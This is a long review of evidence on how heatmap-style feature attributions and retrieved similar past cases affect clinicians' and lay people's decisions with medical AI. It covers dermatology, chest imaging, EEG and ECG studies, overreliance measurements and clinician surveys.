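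Two networks that use only diameter show why. The baseline is a lesion of 2 mm, and the patient's lesion measures 6 mm:

| Diameter | Network A: melanoma | Network B: melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm (baseline) | 20% | 20% |
| 5 mm | 50% | 70% |
| 6 mm (patient) | 60% | 60% |
| 7 mm | 70% | 50% |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference in predicted probability between the patient and the baseline, which is 40 points for both networks. Yet a slightly larger lesion would get a higher probability from network A and a lower one from network B. The attribution depends on the network's output at 2 mm, which may have little to do with its behaviour around 6 mm.

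The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a doctor uses some rule to decide from the attribution alone whether the probability is rising or falling near the patient. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of being right for the least favourable "rising" network, and specificity is its chance of being right for the least favourable "falling" one. For any such rule,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

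A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof requires the set of possible networks to contain pairs like A and B, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might produce networks for which attributions work better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that depend only on the network's behavior near the case, such as the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of measurements. On images, every method was close to guessing, but those tests were about single pixels rather than features a doctor would ask about, such as a border or a pen mark.

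Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the network on altered inputs. One such test is to erase the ink from a photograph and classify it again. A guarantee that covers every possible network requires many runs. In their example, checking whether small changes to ten pixels can noticeably change the output takes about 20,000 runs, even if the output cannot change too abruptly.

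Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose two equally accurate networks predict melanoma, one mainly from a lesion's diameter and the other mainly from its area. A faithful ranking puts diameter first for one network and area first for the other, so retraining can reverse it. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong for one of the networks or leave the two features tied, which makes it incomplete.

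### What attributions can show that past cases cannot

Many X-rays have a small corner label that identifies the scanner. Suppose a hospital uses its portable scanner mostly for very ill patients, and the network has learned to raise the probability of pneumonia when it detects that scanner's label. The nearest neighbours may all have the label, but a doctor comparing lungs could easily overlook it. A faithful heatmap would put a bright spot in the corner of the new X-ray. The doctor could then cover the label and run the network again.

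There is little direct evidence of how often heatmaps reveal such problems. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray network, reports that clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps of correct predictions and found that 9% highlighted artefacts. The review did not test whether those artefacts had changed the predictions.

Attributions also don't need an archive. If a patient has a rare tumour unlike any stored case, the software can still compute a heatmap, whereas the nearest past cases mainly show that the archive has nothing comparable. But a heatmap is poorly suited to showing that the network reacted to something without a specific location, such as the brightness of the whole image.

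### Experiments with people who are not doctors

Two experiments compared how attributions and similar cases affect people's decisions. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports the larger one, which recruited 320 people online. Each person saw photographs with a network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training images. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the network's confidence, or from a program that highlights the main object without using the network.

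| Shown with the label and confidence | Varied images (ImageNet): correct decisions | Dog breeds: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object highlighted | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the varied images, participants made significantly better decisions with the neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the object highlighter. Grad-CAM did about as well as the highlighter, so its heatmaps apparently gave participants little useful information about the network. On dog breeds, participants made significantly worse decisions with either the neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with nothing extra. When the network confused two similar breeds, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and participants accepted the wrong label.

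These percentages come from a deliberately difficult set of images. The network had mislabelled two-thirds of them, half of those because Nguyen and colleagues had altered the images to fool it. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered images in their usual proportions. On dogs, participants with neighbours reached an estimated 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% that the network achieved alone by accepting its confident answers. Participants with heatmaps or confidence alone fell below the network. On the varied images, heatmaps and neighbours both helped.

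The study's design leaves out much of what makes past cases useful as support. The software searched only among training images of the predicted class, so the neighbours' labels always matched the prediction. Participants could judge only whether the pictures looked alike, which is easy with pictures of parrots and hard with unfamiliar dog breeds. In a small follow-up, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with neighbours than with Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%). The match between a heatmap and the object's position hardly predicted whether participants decided correctly, which limits what localisation tests can show about usefulness.

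*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared feature scores with past cases. Its 26 participants judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions an online biography described. They first decided alone, then saw the same cases with a model's prediction. For half of these cases, they also saw LIME's feature scores. For the other half, they also saw the two nearest training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer, which could disagree.

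| Condition | Income: correct decisions | Profession: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With two past cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Feature scores increased overreliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong. When participants had judged a profession correctly on their own and then saw a wrong prediction, they kept the right answer 41% of the time with feature scores and 75% with past cases. For income, the figures were 43% and 50%. Feature scores helped more than past cases when the model was right and the participant had been wrong, because they made people more willing to change their minds.

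The model's record on the two past cases seems to explain much of the benefit. In the decisions that Chen and colleagues report, summed over both tasks, the model had been wrong on both past cases 23 times. It was also wrong on the new case all 23 times, and participants answered correctly in 20 of them. When the model was wrong on the new case but had been right on both past ones, participants answered correctly in only 9 of 33 decisions. Misleading past cases can therefore cause overreliance too.

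The experiment was small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so they were not typical lay users. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the software found neighbours by comparing the original features instead of a network's embeddings. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples worked less well than feature scores. That study showed participants only examples that the model had classified correctly, so they could not learn from the model's mistakes.

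Participants' preferences did not reliably match what helped them. Eleven preferred feature scores and ten preferred past cases, but seven of the eleven had decided more accurately with past cases.

### Marking the matching part of a past case

Several of Chen and colleagues' participants suggested combining past cases with feature attributions, for example by highlighting important words in the past cases. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) presents such a method for images. The software uses an attribution method to find the part of the new image that contributed most to the prediction. It then searches the 50 nearest training images for the part with the closest embedding to that one, considering only parts that were also important to the network's prediction for that training image. The user sees both images with a box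 around the matching parts.

In one example, a network mistook a zebra for a fence. The boxes linked the sky and grass around the zebra to similar backgrounds in training images of fences, which suggested the network had learned to associate those backgrounds with fences. If the user had seen a similar training image without boxes, they would have had to guess which part of the picture mattered.

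Kenny and colleagues then asked 163 people to rate how correct a network's labels were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw a past case with every label, and saw boxes for half of the 24 wrong labels. Most of the 24 were plainly wrong, but seven were arguable, such as "lemon" for a pie decorated with lemon slices. In one of the two sets of images, the arguable labels averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. Kenny and colleagues conclude that boxes help to calibrate people's sense of correctness on ambiguous images, but that cases without boxes do not.

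The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is a fifth of a point and comes from a one-sided test in an analysis that Kenny and colleagues devised after seeing the data. The boxes also made people more favourable towards labels that were officially wrong. That may be reasonable for a photograph that contains both a pie and lemons, but a lesion that looks like both a mole and a melanoma still has only one correct diagnosis.

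*Prediction of oxygen requirement in patients with COVID-19* describes a similar combination in medicine, a chest X-ray system with an atlas of highlighted patches from its training images. The atlas includes a patch only if the network gave the finding a probability of at least 90%. Doctors therefore see clear examples of each finding, but not the cases where the network was unsure.

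## Do clinicians decide better when they see similar past cases?

A dermatologist can use the 50 nearest lesions in two ways. She can compare the new lesion with confirmed melanomas and moles until she recognises it. She can also check their labels and how well the network classified them to decide how far to trust its prediction. The visual comparison would be useful even without a prediction, but the labels help her judge a prediction only if the search can return cases that contradict it. Most experiments with clinicians mix the two uses, so a rise in accuracy does not show which one helped.

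### Two skin studies with opposite results

In the largest of these experiments, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, 2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose dermatoscopic photographs. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Each batch contained 28 images, four for each of seven kinds of lesion. Participants diagnosed the images first without help and then with one form of computer support.

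Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, but it did not improve when they saw similar images found by the same network. They took an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the pictures as they worked through more cases.

The choice of images may explain much of this. The software always showed the four closest stored images for each diagnosis, 28 in all. Every lesion brought up four melanomas and four moles, even if most of the stored images closest to it were melanomas, so the labels gave no hint of the answer. Participants had to find the best match by eye among 28 small pictures, on an interface designed for phones and tablets.

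Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, searched the same public collection of skin images but retrieved the six closest images regardless of diagnosis. Eight residents and one specialist with more than 25 years of experience each diagnosed 100 images without seeing similar ones. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees and shown with the six closest images, whose coloured borders indicated their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 85%. The specialist improved from 85% to 92%, and the residents from an average of 59% to 84%.

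If most of the six neighbours chosen this way have the border colour for "mole", the doctor has in effect received a prediction of "mole". A doctor who always followed the majority would have been right 89% of the time, more often than the nine readers were on average. The whole gain could therefore have come from counting border colours. Two readers beat the majority vote on their own images, so they must have added something, either from the pictures or from what they already knew.

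Over 900 diagnoses, the doctors corrected 224 errors after seeing the neighbours and changed only 20 right answers to wrong ones, 12 of them in line with the majority of neighbours. Twelve is few given that the majority was wrong for about 97 images, but some of those images were probably hard for the doctors too, and they could not change a right answer to a wrong one if their first answer was already wrong. The doctors missed 21 of 64 melanomas without the neighbours and 14 with them. The search was less accurate for melanomas, where 69% of the six nearest images had the right label, compared with 95% for moles. No group diagnosed the images twice without support, so a second look may account for part of the improvement.

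Tschandl and colleagues tested deliberately wrong support only as probabilities. They altered these to favour a random wrong diagnosis and showed them to 155 participants. These participants gained a median of 9.5 percentage points with correct probabilities and lost a median of 6.3 with the altered ones. The altered probabilities misled experts as well as beginners.

### When every case agrees with the model

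Some tools show only cases that carry the predicted label. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this design on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. Each participant assessed 12 photographs with one type of support. One group saw a model's prediction and confidence, and another also saw three similar training images with the predicted label.

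The lay people had to tell melanomas from moles. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they received support:

| Support | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The same, with three similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |

Lay people who saw similar images followed the model somewhat more, whether it was right or wrong. The overall effect was positive (6.3 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone) because the model was right on 10 of the 12 photographs. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, showing the prediction with similar images would stop helping once the model's accuracy fell to about 61%.

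The physicians had a harder task. They had to name a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without help, and support of any kind raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Those who saw only the prediction and its confidence gained the most, 25.8 points, but the differences between types of support were not statistically significant.

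Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Xu says this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the model against it, whereas a lay person uses the model to form an opinion. Medical students doing the same task relied on the model more than the physicians did, which fits his explanation. But the physicians were also right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

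### Scans of the lungs

Diffuse lung diseases are a large group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, and many of them look alike on a CT scan. Radiologists often look up reference images to tell these diseases apart, so a search tool can replace that manual lookup.

Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) tested such a tool with eight readers, who ranged from physicians outside radiology to specialists in chest imaging. According to AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*, they read 80 scans twice, two weeks apart, and the second time the tool supplied the three most similar scans from its database. Coreline Soft, whose software analysed the scans, reports in its summary, *Deep learning based ILD diagnosis by chest CT*, that accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%. Agreement between readers also improved, from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.47.

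*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021) reports a larger gain. Three novices diagnosed 18%, 28% and 44% of 50 scans correctly without help, and 84%, 82% and 90% with the tool two months later. But the tool also contained a textbook and let readers filter the results by clinical information such as smoking, so the similar images may explain only part of the improvement.

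Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, recreated ordinary working conditions more closely. Four residents and four senior radiologists each read 27 scans as they usually would, with books and websites available. About a year later, they read 27 different scans with a prototype tool from the company contextflow also available. When a radiologist drew a box around part of a scan, the tool showed the three most likely patterns of damage, similar cases for each pattern, and a list of diseases to consider. The scans covered 22 diagnoses.

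The abstract gives overall accuracy as 34.7% without the tool and 42.2% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The detailed results show that these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up:

| Readings | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked something up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
| Radiologist looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
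| All | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Accuracy rose by more than five points in each group but by less than two across all readings. This can happen if the tool changed which scans belonged to which group. The radiologists probably looked things up mainly for the hardest scans when they didn't have the tool, and also for scans of medium difficulty when they did. Moving the medium scans would raise average accuracy in both groups, because they were easier than the other scans in the group they joined and harder than those in the group they left.

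The main benefit Röhrich and colleagues report is speed, with reading time down 31.3% after statistical adjustment. However, the average time also fell from 186 to 115 seconds in readings where the radiologist looked nothing up, and so did not use the tool. Those scans may have been easier than the corresponding ones in the first round. The radiologists also had another year of experience by then and knew how the study worked, which could have made them faster with or without the tool.

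A tool can also shorten reading time without saving time overall. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025), three readers assessed scans from 28 patients. With the tool, the time they spent reading a scan fell from 104 to 54 seconds, but the time they spent on research rose from 31 to 81 seconds, so the total stayed at 135 seconds. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, which the abstract describes only as a trend.

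The type of match may explain why Choe and colleagues found a clearer gain in accuracy than Röhrich and colleagues. Choe's readers had to choose among four diseases. The contextflow prototype, which Röhrich and colleagues tested, matched patterns of damage. One pattern can occur in several diseases, so radiologists still had to choose between them even after a perfect match. They also had no access to laboratory results or earlier scans, which can settle a diagnosis when the images alone are not enough.

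Good retrieval results therefore can't replace a test with clinicians. Fujifilm reports that in a 2025 evaluation of its own lung search system, the labels of the five closest cases matched the new scan's label 94% of the time on average for one broad group of diseases and 64% for the rest. These figures measure only the search, and a radiologist using its results might do better or worse than they suggest.

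### A matching case next to the prediction

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a prototype network that sorts EEG brain recordings from intensive care patients into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Because it is a prototype network, it uses the past case shown on the screen in calculating its prediction.

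Eight people completed the test, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with support and once without. Some had support in the first round and the others in the second, which guards against practice effects better than always testing support last. Average accuracy was 47% without support and 71% with it, and every participant improved. Decisions took 32 seconds with support and 25 without.

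The support consisted of a matching prototype and a bar chart of the network's predictions for each class. No group saw the chart without the prototype. In the skin study by Tschandl and colleagues, a similar display of probabilities raised accuracy by 13 points without any past cases, so the chart may account for much of the 24-point gain here. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the results may not carry over to ambiguous recordings, where a doctor would most want help.

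### Similar cases in place of a verdict

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) removed the prediction. They worried that doctors who are given answers may stop thinking for themselves and gradually lose their skills. They call their alternative "frictional" because it deliberately leaves the doctor some work to do.

Ten orthopaedic spine specialists and six residents looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. After the doctor gave an initial diagnosis for an X-ray, the software showed the two most similar past cases with that diagnosis and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then made a final decision. A doctor who answered "fracture" would see two fractures and one healthy spine, whatever the X-ray showed. The number of cases with each label therefore contained no information about the right answer, as in the skin study with four images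 per diagnosis.

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and five for the worse. If good and bad changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The readers in Gassner and colleagues' study changed at least 27% of their diagnoses after seeing neighbours whose labels did point to an answer.

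Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the residents did, but the residents started out more accurate (83% against 76%). The residents still rated the cases as more useful than the specialists did, so ratings of usefulness are a poor guide to whether a tool improves decisions. Similarly, the pathologists who preferred an adjustable image search did not become measurably more accurate with it.

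This design leaves out the prediction, so a wrong one can't mislead doctors, but the cases still can, as the five changes for the worse show. Doctors also lose the benefit of an accurate model. A tool can keep that benefit and still ask for the doctor's own diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues recommend this order for tools that show a prediction, because participants who saw the model's answer first tended to defer to it more.

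### Atlas or evidence?

Two experiments, one with skin images and one with spinal X-rays, come closest to testing past cases only as reference images, because the labels did not reveal the answer. Neither showed a clear improvement. The large gains came from tools that also conveyed an answer, through the similar cases' labels or a chart of predictions, or that came with a textbook. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the model's accuracy rather than from the images. However, the comparison is indirect because the studies also differed in their participants, diseases and displays.

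An atlas also works only if the reader can tell the diseases apart by eye. Similar images made decisions worse for dog breeds that look alike, and many lung diseases look alike too. A doctor with little experience may not know which differences to look for, but can still go with the colour that most of the borders share. This would explain why the Zurich residents gained far more than the specialist. Tschandl and colleagues likewise found that the least experienced participants gained the most from the network's probabilities.

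These findings are less certain because the samples are small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias. The Zurich skin study, the EEG study and all four lung studies had fewer than ten.

None of these experiments separately tests the use of past cases to judge a prediction. Doctors in the Zurich study saw neighbours but no separate prediction to check against them, and those in the study by Xu and colleagues saw a prediction but only neighbours that agreed with it. *Can surgeons trust AI?* (Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing surgeons similar patients and whether the model was right about each one, but does not test the idea. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a test, but its 26 participants worked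 on incomes and professions, not diagnoses.

The skin clinic could run such a test with 100 lesions, of which the network has classified 85 correctly and 15 incorrectly. One group of dermatologists would see only the prediction. A second group would also see how many of the 50 nearest lesions had each diagnosis and how often the network had been right about them. A third group would see all of this and pictures of the nearest lesions. If the numbers help doctors judge how well similar cases support a prediction, the second group should reject more of the 15 wrong predictions than the first, and still accept as many of the 85 correct ones. Any further improvement in the third group would come from the pictures.

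## How do the two kinds of explanation compare when clinicians use them?

Suppose the skin clinic must choose between showing its dermatologists a heatmap and showing them the 50 nearest lesions. Studies that could guide the choice measure different things: which display clinicians prefer, how much they trust the network, how often their diagnoses are right, and how often they accept a wrong prediction. A display can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, if the network is right about 85 lesions in 100, a display that leads dermatologists to accept every prediction might raise their trust, and even their accuracy if it was below 85% before, but they would also repeat all 15 of the network's errors.

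### Heartbeats and their neighbours

The experiment closest to the clinic's choice used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh et al., 2021) compared nearest neighbours with highlights from LIME, the attribution method that fits a simple model around a single case. Eleven physicians and three medical students sorted single heartbeats into four classes: normal beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers (ventricular), extra beats that start above them (supraventricular), and fusion beats, which combine a normal beat with a ventricular one.

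A neural network trained on 81,123 labelled beats classified 98.3% of test beats correctly. Most beats were normal, however, and its accuracy was only about 70% on the two rarest classes, supraventricular and fusion beats.

For the neighbour display, the software used the 32 numbers in the network's last hidden layer as the embedding to find the 50 closest training beats. A bar chart counted their labels, and a row of 50 coloured dots showed them in order of similarity. Participants could select any stretch of dots to see those beats overlaid. Similar beats almost merged into a single line, while dissimilar ones formed a tangle. Suresh and colleagues left out the distances because physicians would not be able to interpret them. Participants could see which neighbours were closest, but had to judge from the drawings whether any were close.

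The LIME display showed the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the sections of the beat that mattered most. In a third condition, participants saw the neighbours and could also edit the beat. Each condition contained 12 beats, four of them with wrong predictions. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction, on average:

| Prediction | LIME highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
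|---|---|---|---|
| Right (8 beats) | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong (4 beats) | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With LIME, participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with right ones. Seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the correct class at first, then saw a wrong prediction and found reasons to accept it. One was about to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and decided that its shape was normal. The highlights marked a section of the beat but didn't show which feature of that section had affected the prediction. One participant asked whether the model was using the height or the width.

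Participants could check the prediction against the neighbours. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal beats, so the prediction was "normal", which was wrong. A participant noticed that the new beat had no P-wave, a small bump before the main spike. The supraventricular neighbours also lacked a P-wave, while the normal ones had one. The participant correctly chose "supraventricular".

The drop from 73% to 48% is large, but it comes from about 56 decisions in each condition, on only four wrong predictions. Differences between participants probably don't explain the drop, since it is about 2.6 times its standard error, even when that error is calculated as if the two conditions had different participants. The choice of beats might explain it, if the wrong predictions in the LIME condition happened to be more plausible.

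The two displays also used different prediction rules. The LIME display gave the network's most probable class, while the neighbour display gave the most common label among the 50 neighbours, so the cases on the screen were the basis for its prediction. When a vote among neighbours is wrong, it is often divided, and participants could see the division in the bar chart. No group saw the bar chart without the drawings, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of counting labels from that of comparing heartbeats.

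Participants' agreement with the predictions also doesn't measure their accuracy, because those who did not accept a wrong prediction often asked for more information instead of giving the right diagnosis. If accepting a right prediction and not accepting a wrong one both count as good responses, participants responded well 52% of the time with LIME and 64% with neighbours. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 67%, because eight of the 12 were right.

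### What the neighbours revealed about the labels

Some neighbours looked almost identical but had different labels. The physicians who labelled the data could see the beats before and after each one, which a doctor needs in order to tell, for example, that a beat came early. The network received every beat on its own. One participant wanted to know why some beats that looked abnormal were labelled "normal". Another guessed that the labels were probably correct and that the model was not using all the information behind them.

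Clinicians could not have reached this question from LIME's highlights, which contain no labels from past cases. The answer also affects what a doctor should do about conflicting neighbours. If 25 of 50 similar beats are normal and 25 are supraventricular, the even split only means that a single beat is not enough to decide, and the diagnosis may still be clear from the full recording.

Participants did not find every problem this way. When a rare kind of beat had poorly matching neighbours, they did not realise that the training data might contain too few such beats until Suresh and colleagues explained it.

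The editor let participants test more directly what had caused a prediction, as with erasing the pen marks from a photograph of a lesion. They could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen a beat and see how its neighbours changed. One participant thought that the model had classified a beat as ventricular because it was narrow. After the participant stretched the beat, most of its neighbours were normal, and the participant became more confident in the prediction. But ventricular beats usually have a broad main spike, as another participant pointed out. The test had correctly shown that width affected the prediction, but a model that classifies a beat as ventricular because it is narrow arguably deserves less confidence.

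### A box on the X-ray or a typical example

A larger experiment, published in 2024, gave a less favourable result for examples. Its participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from what appeared to be an AI tool. In fact, radiologists had prepared the advice and the explanations. The advice was wrong for two of the eight X-rays.

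The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one of two kinds of explanation. One group saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found the patient's X-ray similar to it.

| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
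| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians with boxes were significantly more accurate. When it was wrong, they were slightly less accurate, but that difference could easily be chance. They also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning roughly that people rely on advice without verifying it. Simple trust saves time when the advice is right, but increases the risk of overreliance when it is wrong. Physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful, so ratings alone would not have revealed these effects.

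The advantage of the box varied from case to case. With correct advice, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. For a collapsed right lung, the figure was 97% in both groups. A box shows physicians where the patient's fracture is. If they see a typical example from another patient instead, they still have to find the fracture themselves.

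Neither explanation closely resembles what software would produce. Expert radiologists drew the boxes, so the boxes were probably more accurate than real heatmaps. In tests by Saporta and colleagues, even the best attribution method located disease less accurately than radiologists did. Unlike nearest neighbours, each example was a single X-ray chosen to illustrate the suggested diagnosis, so it always agreed with the advice. The 50 heartbeats could include conflicting labels, which may be why they seemed to protect participants from wrong predictions when the typical X-rays did not.

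The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can only compare the two explanations. It cannot show whether either one made physicians more likely to accept wrong advice than they would have been with no explanation.

### What clinicians say they prefer and trust

Surveys have compared attributions with similar patients directly. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, about a network that reads a patient's admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Each clinician saw one example of each of four explanations:

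- words highlighted by LIME
- words highlighted according to the network's attention weights
- the three most similar past patients with the predicted outcome
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4.

Fifteen clinicians liked the written reasons best, and 12 preferred LIME. Similar patients came last for use in real clinical settings, but more clinicians said that similar patients increased their trust than said so about either kind of highlighting. Hou and Wang suggest that past cases resemble the experience clinicians already rely on.

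That trust had a weak basis, because the search considered only patients with the predicted outcome and so could never find a case that contradicted the prediction. The survey did not measure decisions, so it cannot show whether the added trust would have helped or harmed patients.

The low ranking may also be due more to this particular search than to the use of past cases in general. Fourteen clinicians wanted better explanations from the similar patients, including closer matches and more relevant highlights. Hou and Wang acknowledge they had trouble training the search because they had no labelled data on which patients are similar.

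Written reasons, the most popular explanation in Hou and Wang's survey, may also carry a risk. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Explanations in words led to overreliance. The two studies used different tasks, so the written reasons in the survey may not have the same effect, but the finding is a reason not to choose an explanation by popularity alone.

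Attributions did best in a newer study that compared three kinds of explanation. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The attributions scored individual measurements, such as a patient's oxygen supply at a given hour. The counterfactuals showed how the measurements would have to differ for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold. The rules listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient above it.

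Participants rated the explanations from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also ranked the five measurements that they considered most important for each patient's risk, and could revise this ranking after each explanation. Average results were:

| | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Helped me understand the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
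| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The statements in the table are paraphrases. Attributions did best on every measure, though the differences were small. When Brown and colleagues asked at the end about each kind of explanation in general, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

Two features of the design may have favoured attributions. Each attribution display included the five highest-scoring measurements and any others that appeared in the counterfactual or rule for the same patient. Attribution displays therefore showed 5.6 measurements on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other explanations. The ranking task also suited attributions, because they score the measurements to be ranked.

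The participants saw no past cases. The counterfactuals were the closest thing to past cases, because the software made them by replacing some of the patient's measurements with values from the training data. But participants did not see what had happened to the patients those values came from. Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals use attributions as the main explanation, but their study gives no reason to prefer attributions to similar patients. Nearly half of the participants wanted to see several kinds of explanation together.

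All five patients in the study were at high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they appeared to be, so more trust in these predictions was appropriate. We cannot tell from this study whether attributions would also have increased trust in a false alarm, which is what matters for judging overreliance.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) did include wrong advice in their study, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*. They tested four kinds of explanation, with examples and counterfactuals as separate categories, on 41 medical practitioners who had to approve or reject prescriptions. How much practitioners thought an explanation helped them judge when to trust the tool depended on its type and on whether the display suited their work. Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, a short description of the task, warns that explanations of various kinds can introduce a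 risk of overreliance. The tool was a mock-up and, according to Lu, trust was self-reported, so the study is better evidence of how practitioners experience examples than of whether neighbours from a real network would help them detect its errors.

### A review that favours examples

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Attributions appeared in 37 of the studies and examples in 11. They conclude that attributions often improve clinicians' opinion of an AI system but rarely improve their diagnoses, and that examples have produced the most consistently positive results. They rate about 60% of the studies as at high risk of bias, and about two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer evaluators.

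Some of the larger studies support the verdict on attributions. In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons classified brain tumours on MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were wrong. Carlile and colleagues tested an AI system with heatmaps in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing its output.

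The review's conclusion about examples is harder to apply to past cases. Of the ten uses of example-based methods it lists, five are of counterfactuals, three of prototype methods and two of influence functions. Counterfactual images have no recorded outcomes, so they cannot support a prediction. The list does not include retrieval of similar cases, although the review discusses one study that used it. The review does not cite the skin study by Gassner and colleagues or the lung studies by Choe and colleagues and by Röhrich and colleagues, all of which tested similar cases with clinicians.

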